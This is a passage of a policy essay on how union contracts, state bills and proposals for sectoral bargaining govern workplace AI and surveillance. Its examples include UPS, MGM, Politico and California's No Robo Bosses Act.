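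Under the Culinary Union's contract with MGM, a worker who loses a job to technology gets $2,000 for each year of service and six months of health and pension benefits. MGM must also offer training to anyone whose work the technology affects. Pappageorge has said that the Culinary Union has invoked its technology protections since 2023, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Las Vegas hospitality braces for AI, but automation leads the way*. Training helps only if workers have a job to move into, and many contracts promise displaced workers only preference for future vacancies. The UPS agreement goes further by reserving for union members any new work that replaces or modifies their own, and UPS must train them for it.

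### Limits on surveillance

An earlier UPS contract barred the company from firing a driver on the basis of technology alone. TDU, a reform group within the Teamsters, warned in *UPS Installs On-Truck Surveillance Cameras* that UPS could still use technology as the basis for lesser discipline. The 2023 agreement covered lesser discipline too by replacing "discharged" with "disciplined", and it extended the protection from drivers to all employees.

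A ban on discipline based "solely" on tracking data still lets a supervisor use the data to decide which driver to follow, watch that driver for a morning, and base the discipline on what the supervisor saw. A complete ban on using the data would close this gap. Major-league baseball players, who are harder to replace than most workers, have something close to a complete ban where their pay is concerned. According to Kresge, their 2017 contract makes wearable sensors "wholly voluntary" and bars teams from using the data to set salaries.

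The 2023 agreement also bans cameras that face the driver, and the Teamsters told members that UPS must prove any such cameras are disabled. *UPS using AI surveillance cameras from Lytx to monitor drivers* (2025), published by WSWS, a socialist news site that calls the contract a sellout, alleges that the company monitors drivers with AI cameras anyway. The contract allows forward-facing cameras that also have an inward lens, so a driver who sees a lens cannot tell whether it is recording. Enforcing such a ban therefore depends on the union being able to inspect the equipment.

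### Human review and generative AI

Many recent clauses require a human in the loop, a person who must review, or be able to override, an automated system's recommendations. Journalists at Politico won such a rule in their first contract, in 2024. The contract also required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing AI tools that would materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs.

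Politico then published AI-generated summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention on its homepage without human editing. It also offered subscribers a tool that wrote policy reports, which no editor checked. The union filed grievances in August 2024. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found that the company had broken the rules on notice, bargaining and human oversight. Politico later agreed to shut down the report tool and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *VICTORY*.

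The Politico case is strong evidence that a precise clause can stop a product, but the ruling took 15 months and came long after the convention was over. It was also an easy case, because nobody had reviewed the text. It would be much harder to win a grievance over an editor who approves 200 AI summaries a shift without time to read them. A rule on human review needs some limit on workload, because a reviewer without time to read mainly serves to take the blame.

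The technology publisher Ziff Davis has a contract with a permissive generative AI clause. Anything AI creates must have "the editorial review of human beings with editing responsibilities", Nieman Lab reported, but the contract places no specific restrictions on what AI may do. An AI system could therefore draft whole articles if an editor directed and reviewed the work. The Writers Guild agreement is stricter because it lets screenwriters refuse to use a text generator.

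AI clauses have spread quickly in journalism. NewsGuild president Jon Schleuss told Axios that the union had between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions by July 2026.

### What unions ask for

Contracts contain only what an employer was willing to sign. To find out what unions want, Mishal Khan and Kung Feng of the Labor Center read their public statements. *A First Look at Labor's AI Values* (Khan and Feng 2025) analyzes 17 documents by 15 unions and other worker organizations. The version summarized in *An Alternative Vision for the Future of Tech and Work* covers 19 documents by 17 organizations.

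Khan and Feng found that none of the statements called for an outright ban on AI, which makes them milder in that respect than some contracts from the 1940s. The organizations want basic guardrails, such as human decisions on hiring and firing, protection from discrimination, and control over data. They want workers to be at the center of technology adoption, with a right to bargain over "if, when, and how" employers deploy a system. They also want AI to improve jobs and workers to share in the productivity gains. Many statements also address issues beyond the workplace, such as the environment, inequality and democracy.

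The agreement partly reflects which organizations publish statements. Mills Rodrigo (2025) reports in *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* that some large unions, including the United Auto Workers, have said little about AI. Unions also respond differently to actual systems. The Teamsters have lobbied for laws that would keep a human driver in self-driving trucks, while the American Federation of Teachers has taken money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers in AI.

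The demands about design are ambitious. Khan and Feng summarize them as making workers part of the design and development of technology "from the outset". CWA wants workers represented at every stage of developing AI tools, and the AFL-CIO, in its *Introduction*, extends this to research. Feng told Mills Rodrigo that there was "a lot of cohesion" on involving affected workers in both design and deployment. This is close to what Bernhardt called governance in 2017.

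The contracts match the demands best on guardrails. The UPS rule on discipline and Politico's rule on human oversight are what the statements call for. Unions have won a say over how, and sometimes when, technology is deployed, but ZeniMax and UPS still largely decide whether to deploy it. Environmental damage and threats to democracy are hard to cover in a contract because employers have no duty to bargain over them.

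The gap is widest on design. Of the recent clauses, MGM's comes closest to giving a union a role in design. According to Pappageorge, the company must involve the Culinary Union in choosing prototypes and vendors. A vendor that wants a large casino company's business may then have a reason to build something housekeepers find acceptable. But the union still only helps choose among products that others have decided to make. Kresge did find precedents for a larger role, in contracts that gave a union a part in engineering and design decisions.

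Article 15 of the ZeniMax contract gives the testers no part in developing AI, although its principles cover the "development and utilization" of AI. ZeniMax should have been a good place to try including workers in development, because its owner, Microsoft, develops AI itself. Microsoft had written the principles before bargaining with the union began.

Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said in a statement Malone quotes that the AFL-CIO's efforts to limit productivity gains from AI would slow the growth of wages and the economy. He would rather Congress improve programs for displaced workers. His objection has some force against clauses that keep a technology out altogether, but much less against notice, severance or review by an editor, which are most of what unions have won so far.

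## How far bargaining can govern AI: Bernhardt's position and the evidence of 2025 and 2026

Contracts protect only workers who have a union, but by 2025 state legislators were considering many of the same issues for workers without one. Khan and Bernhardt (2025), in *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies*, reviewed that year's bills, drawing on a Labor Center guide to more than 350 bills and laws. Most of the article is about legislation, but it also presents their views on generative AI and the role of bargaining.

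They write that generative AI threatens to make a wide range of workers train their own replacements. An employer usually holds much of what its employees write, record or design. It can train a system on that material to produce more of the same, and the employees may never learn that their work was used.

As an example of a remedy, they cite the New York FAIR News Act, a bill that would require media employers to get workers' consent and give them a chance to bargain before training generative AI on their creative work. Hollywood screenwriters have won less, as their 2026 contract entitles them only to notice of certain licenses. The bill would also require disclaimers on news content made with AI, according to the New York State Assembly's *Fahy, Rozic, Coalition Urge Passage of NY FAIR NEWS Act*. It was in committee in January 2026, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

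Khan and Bernhardt also object to statements like "AI is going to automate all our jobs" because they leave out the companies that design the technology, the investors who fund it, the vendors who turn it into products and the employers who install it. They consider the belief that job loss is inevitable one of the biggest obstacles to good policy. Bernhardt made a similar complaint in 2017 about supporters of a basic income.

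Khan and Bernhardt conclude that workers "need more than good laws", and repeat the 2021 demand that workers share in decisions about technology. That would take regulation of AI developers, public investment in research that benefits workers, and a large expansion of the right to organize and bargain over technology. But in this article bargaining is one part of a program whose "bedrock" is strong legal standards for employers, and they do not say what form the wider bargaining rights should take.

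### Whether technology clauses give workers a say

The survey that Equitable Growth published in March 2026 is the broadest study so far of whether technology clauses make a difference to the workers they cover. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a professor of government at Columbia University, designed it with two colleagues, and the polling company YouGov interviewed 1,634 union members in January and February 2025. The questions covered electronic monitoring and automated management, but not generative AI.

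Members read a list of six things a contract might require of an employer: notifying workers before introducing monitoring tools, explaining how it will use the data, limiting what it collects, and letting workers see the data, correct it, and dispute decisions based on it. They then rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that they understood how tracking tools affected their job and that they had "meaningful input" into how their employer used technology.

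Thirty-eight percent said their contract had at least one of the six provisions. Forty-two percent did not know, leaving about 20 percent who said it had none. The true share could be well above 38 percent, though some members may have reported a clause their contract lacks. Notice was the most common provision, reported by 23 percent.

Members who reported a provision scored 0.76 points higher on understanding and 1.03 points higher on input than those who did not. When Hertel-Fernandez adjusted for demographics, industry and union, the gaps shrank to 0.55 and 0.75, still large for a five-point scale. Black and Hispanic members were more likely than white members to report a provision. That matters because, in earlier surveys, 82 percent of Black workers reported some electronic monitoring at work, compared with 65 percent of white workers.

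Hertel-Fernandez says these differences do not prove that the clauses caused anything. Unions that had prepared to strike, or had invited members into bargaining sessions, were about seven percentage points more likely to have a provision. Such unions may well make their members feel influential whatever the contract says. The differences could also arise because people who follow workplace technology closely are more likely both to know about a clause and to feel informed.

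Two of the detailed results call for more caution. Members who dated their last negotiation to 2021 or earlier reported provisions most often, at 51 percent, compared with 36 percent for contracts from 2024 and 2025. Some members in the earlier group may have misremembered, since Kresge had the impression from reading contracts that technology language has been growing more specific, and many contracts from 2021 would have expired by the time of the survey. Members also felt more influential where they reported rights to notice, explanation, access or correction, but not where they reported limits on data collection or a right to dispute decisions. Their sense of influence may depend more on what the employer tells them than on what they can stop.

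About a quarter of members said they understood the tools but had no influence over them. The survey is good evidence that technology clauses are associated with members feeling they have a say. It did not measure whether clauses save jobs, raise pay or prevent injuries.

### Few workers have a union contract

Marty Manley, a former Machinists Union leader and assistant US secretary of labor, argues in an essay for American Compass, a conservative think tank, that traditional unions "cannot help much" with AI. By his figures, unions represent fewer than 6 percent of private-sector workers, down from a peak of about 35 percent in 1954. The share is about 18 percent in utilities and 16 percent in transportation, but under 2 percent in finance, insurance, software and professional services. Unions organize between 40,000 and 90,000 private-sector workers a year, in a labor market of 135 million.

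The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026) reports that legal services, finance and office administration are among the sectors most exposed to AI and among the least unionized, a pattern that researchers at the Brookings Institution call the "Great Mismatch". Hertel-Fernandez found something similar for monitoring. Across the nine industries he could compare, union members reported, if anything, the fewest provisions where workers reported the most monitoring. Nine industries are too few to establish a trend, but they give reason to doubt that bargaining is reaching the workers who most need it.

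Khan and Bernhardt propose legislation that covers every worker. Others have proposed sectoral bargaining, in which one or more unions negotiate with several employers and the agreement binds all workplaces in an industry or region, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ*. The writers' agreement resembles this because many studios are party to it, but it binds only the companies that sign, while a sectoral agreement would also cover a non-union competitor.

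US labor law has not traditionally provided for sectoral bargaining, and the National Labor Relations Act mostly prevents states from setting up their own systems for private employers. In the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, published in November 2026, Patrick Oakford proposes that Congress lift that restriction for bargaining over AI between unions and groups of employers. He also discusses industry standard boards. New York's Fast-Food Wage Board, which has representatives of workers, employers and the state, is an existing example. Harvard's Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Expansive Board* (2026) is a model state law for setting standards across an industry. Its drafters argue that bargaining with one employer at a time is poorly suited to industry-wide problems such as AI, and they want sectoral bargaining to supplement it.

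The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, also from November 2026, puts more weight on ordinary unions. Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders argue that workers are best placed to identify how AI affects their jobs, and that unions enable them to win protection. They want Congress to pass the PRO Act, a long-stalled bill that would penalize employers for retaliating against organizers and help new unions reach a first contract. The AFL-CIO's technology institute is a partner in the series, so the brief is partly the labor movement's case. An earlier Economic Policy Institute report, *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, suggested that Congress take the smaller step of clarifying workers' right to bargain over AI. That could settle whether an employer must negotiate before replacing people with software, a question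 the Labor Board has left open.

Some union supporters are skeptical of sectoral bargaining. The Nation's *How Workers Can Achieve Real Power* asks what happens if the two sides deadlock, how the system would work under an administration hostile to workers, and how to keep national minimums from becoming the most anyone gets. It favors making it easier to form unions and letting industry-wide agreements grow out of them. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* replies in effect that high union membership is sometimes not enough.

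An industry-wide agreement would suit rules that can stay the same for years, such as notice requirements, limits on surveillance or a ban on firing by algorithm. It would be much less suited to governing a particular AI product, which may change several times before hundreds of employers agree on terms. These proposals would in principle solve the problem of coverage, but all except the state boards need Congress to act, so the problem remains unsolved for now.

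### What California can take from contracts

California came close to enacting the kind of law that Khan and Bernhardt want. In September 2025 the legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act, SB 7, one of the first bills of its kind to reach any governor. Such bills generally require employers to tell workers when an algorithm contributes to a decision about them, and many require a person to make the final decision, as Bernhardt, Kresge and Suleiman proposed in 2021. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7 that October, objecting that its notice requirements would apply to even the most harmless tools.

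Khan and Bernhardt describe an unprecedented increase in lobbying by technology companies against AI bills. They also report that California's privacy agency weakened its rules on automated decisions after the industry opposed them. So strong laws have also been hard to win, even in a state where Democrats control the legislature and unions have considerable influence.

Newsom returned to the subject on May 21, 2026, with Executive Order N-6-26. It directed the state's Labor and Workforce Development Agency to review, by October 15, how collective bargaining is dealing with AI and how it gives workers a say in adopting technology. The order refers to existing contracts with "measures to ensure consultation, consent, and compensation", according to Duane Morris' *California State Agencies Ordered to Study the Impact of AI in Employment* (2026). The order also called for reviews of severance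 and of the state's law on advance notice of layoffs, both due by November 17, but it created no new rights for workers or duties for employers.

*Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026) describes the bargaining review more narrowly, as a search for ways bargaining "has delivered positive outcomes for workers". A review framed that way would collect the successes. It would be more useful to know how often employers ignored the clauses unions won, how long unions took to enforce them, and what unions gave up to get them.

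California cannot require private employers covered by the National Labor Relations Act to bargain over more AI decisions. Federal law sets the mandatory subjects of bargaining for these employers, and states may not add to them, as Littler, a law firm that represents employers, points out. The same rule could invalidate the bargaining requirement in New York's news bill, though a requirement of consent alone would be more likely to survive a legal challenge.

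The state can, however, write into law the terms that unions have bargained for. Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Aims to Soften AI's Impact on Workers* suggests that California might use contract provisions as a template for employment law covering both union and non-union employers. If so, the Labor Center's inventory of contracts could help legislators as well as union negotiators.

SB 951, a bill pending when Newsom signed the order, would have required certain employers to give at least 60 days' written notice before technology displaced 25 or more workers within a 30-day period. Politico's journalists also get 60 days' notice, but they have a union to bargain for them and take violations to arbitration. Non-union workers given notice under the bill could have looked for another job, but they would have had nobody to negotiate for them. If their employer gave no notice, they would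 have had to depend on a state agency or a private lawyer.

### Whether unions block useful technology

Manley's essay also says that many unions become reflexively hostile to new technology, a problem that wider coverage could make worse. He recalls a shop steward at a Westinghouse machine shop warning him that helping engineers automate his job meant "killing good union jobs". He admits to some of this hostility himself. As a Machinists Union leader, he drew up a dozen unreasonable demands to block employee-participation schemes that might compete with the union, until an aerospace executive agreed to all of them.

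His explanation is mostly about incentives. A new tool usually affects a whole industry, but a US union can at best bargain with one company at a time. That company resists bargaining over technology because it fears that any concession will put it at a disadvantage against competitors. The union has little influence and cannot predict what the tool will do, so it falls back on opposition. If he is right, the objection is partly an argument for sectoral bargaining, since no company would lose market share to competitors by following a rule that binds them all.

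Some evidence supports the hostility. Unions have backed bills requiring a human in self-driving trucks, which would preserve jobs whether or not the human made the trucks safer. Long Beach, California, limits the number of automated checkout counters in stores, and shoppers bear some of the cost. Bargaining can also favor current workers, as the dockworkers' container deal and the layoff promise at ABC News did.

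But the union statements that Khan and Feng read don't show general opposition to AI, and most union contracts don't either. The National Domestic Workers Alliance, which organizes workers who mostly have no right to bargain under federal law, has built its own AI tool, Ask Aya. According to the Roosevelt Institute, it explains workers' rights and coaches workers for conversations with employers. Domestic workers helped design it.

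Virginia Doellgast and Nell Geiser go further and argue that worker power can improve how companies use AI. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*, they contend that minimum standards and bargaining put "productive constraints" on employers, which lead them to invest in workers' skills and discretion. They rely partly on a case study of Deutsche Telekom, where German law gives elected works councils a right to co-decide on technology that can monitor employees. The case is therefore better evidence for their argument about institutions than for what a US union could achieve.

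Manley would like the United States to try works councils and worker representatives on company boards. He cites research suggesting that board representation in Germany and Scandinavia increased business investment without raising pay, output or layoffs. That should reassure anyone who fears that worker voice discourages investment, but it also suggests that board seats alone do not get workers a larger share of the gains.

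### When AI can do the whole job

In 2017 Bernhardt warned against concentrating on job loss, because most technology changed particular tasks and left the job in place. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, now complete whole assignments, especially in software. Fisher Phillips notes that employers have cited AI as a factor in a wave of technology layoffs. Employers may have other reasons for those layoffs, and completing an assignment is still not the same as doing a whole job. But it is now much less safe to assume that technology will mostly change tasks within jobs.

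Bank tellers show how the answer can change over time. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers each branch needed, but banks opened more branches, and the number of US tellers doubled from about 300,000 in 1970 to around 600,000 in 2010. A union that concluded in 2005 that technology was good for tellers would have been right for a few years. Then customers moved to banking apps. Manley, citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics, puts the number of full-time tellers in 2024 at about 347,400, and the bureau projects a further fall of 13 percent by 2034.

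This is a serious problem for bargaining because a union's leverage depends largely on the employer needing its members. Dockworkers could win pensions in exchange for accepting containers because ships still could not be unloaded without them. Screenwriters could stop production in 2023. Workers can threaten very little by walking out once an AI system performs their tasks adequately. A union has its best chance of winning severance, retraining or a share of the gains before that point, but neither side then knows how good the system will be, and the union may have trouble persuading members to give up a pay rise for protection against it. In software, where agents have advanced furthest, almost nobody has a union to negotiate such an agreement.

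Khan and Bernhardt would reply that this happens because companies choose to build systems that replace people, and that they could build other kinds. They also warn that employers can automate by default even when it does not improve productivity. They are right that companies decide, but an individual employer may have little choice if its competitors can do the same work for a fraction of the cost. The argument is stronger when applied to rules that bind all competitors, or to the developers and public funders who choose what to build. It therefore supports the parts of their program that lie outside ordinary bargaining.

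Some states already reserve certain work for people by law. Illinois prohibits replacing mental health workers and community college faculty with AI, and Nevada has a similar law for mental health counselors in schools. Khan and Bernhardt also found scores of bills in 2025 that would keep a human in the loop. The weaker bills would require only that a person review the AI's output, while the stronger ones, including some for nurses and media workers, would let workers reject or override it without fear of discipline. Civil society groups sponsored many of these bills, which Khan and Bernhardt take as a sign that the public wants people to perform key functions in education, health care and government.

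That public support is likely to be strongest where people care who does the work, as they do with nurses and teachers. Few customers will campaign to keep people processing their invoices. For workers in such jobs, most of whom also have no union, the more realistic protections are notice, severance, income support and some share of the profits from automation, which is close to what Bernhardt called mitigation in 2017.
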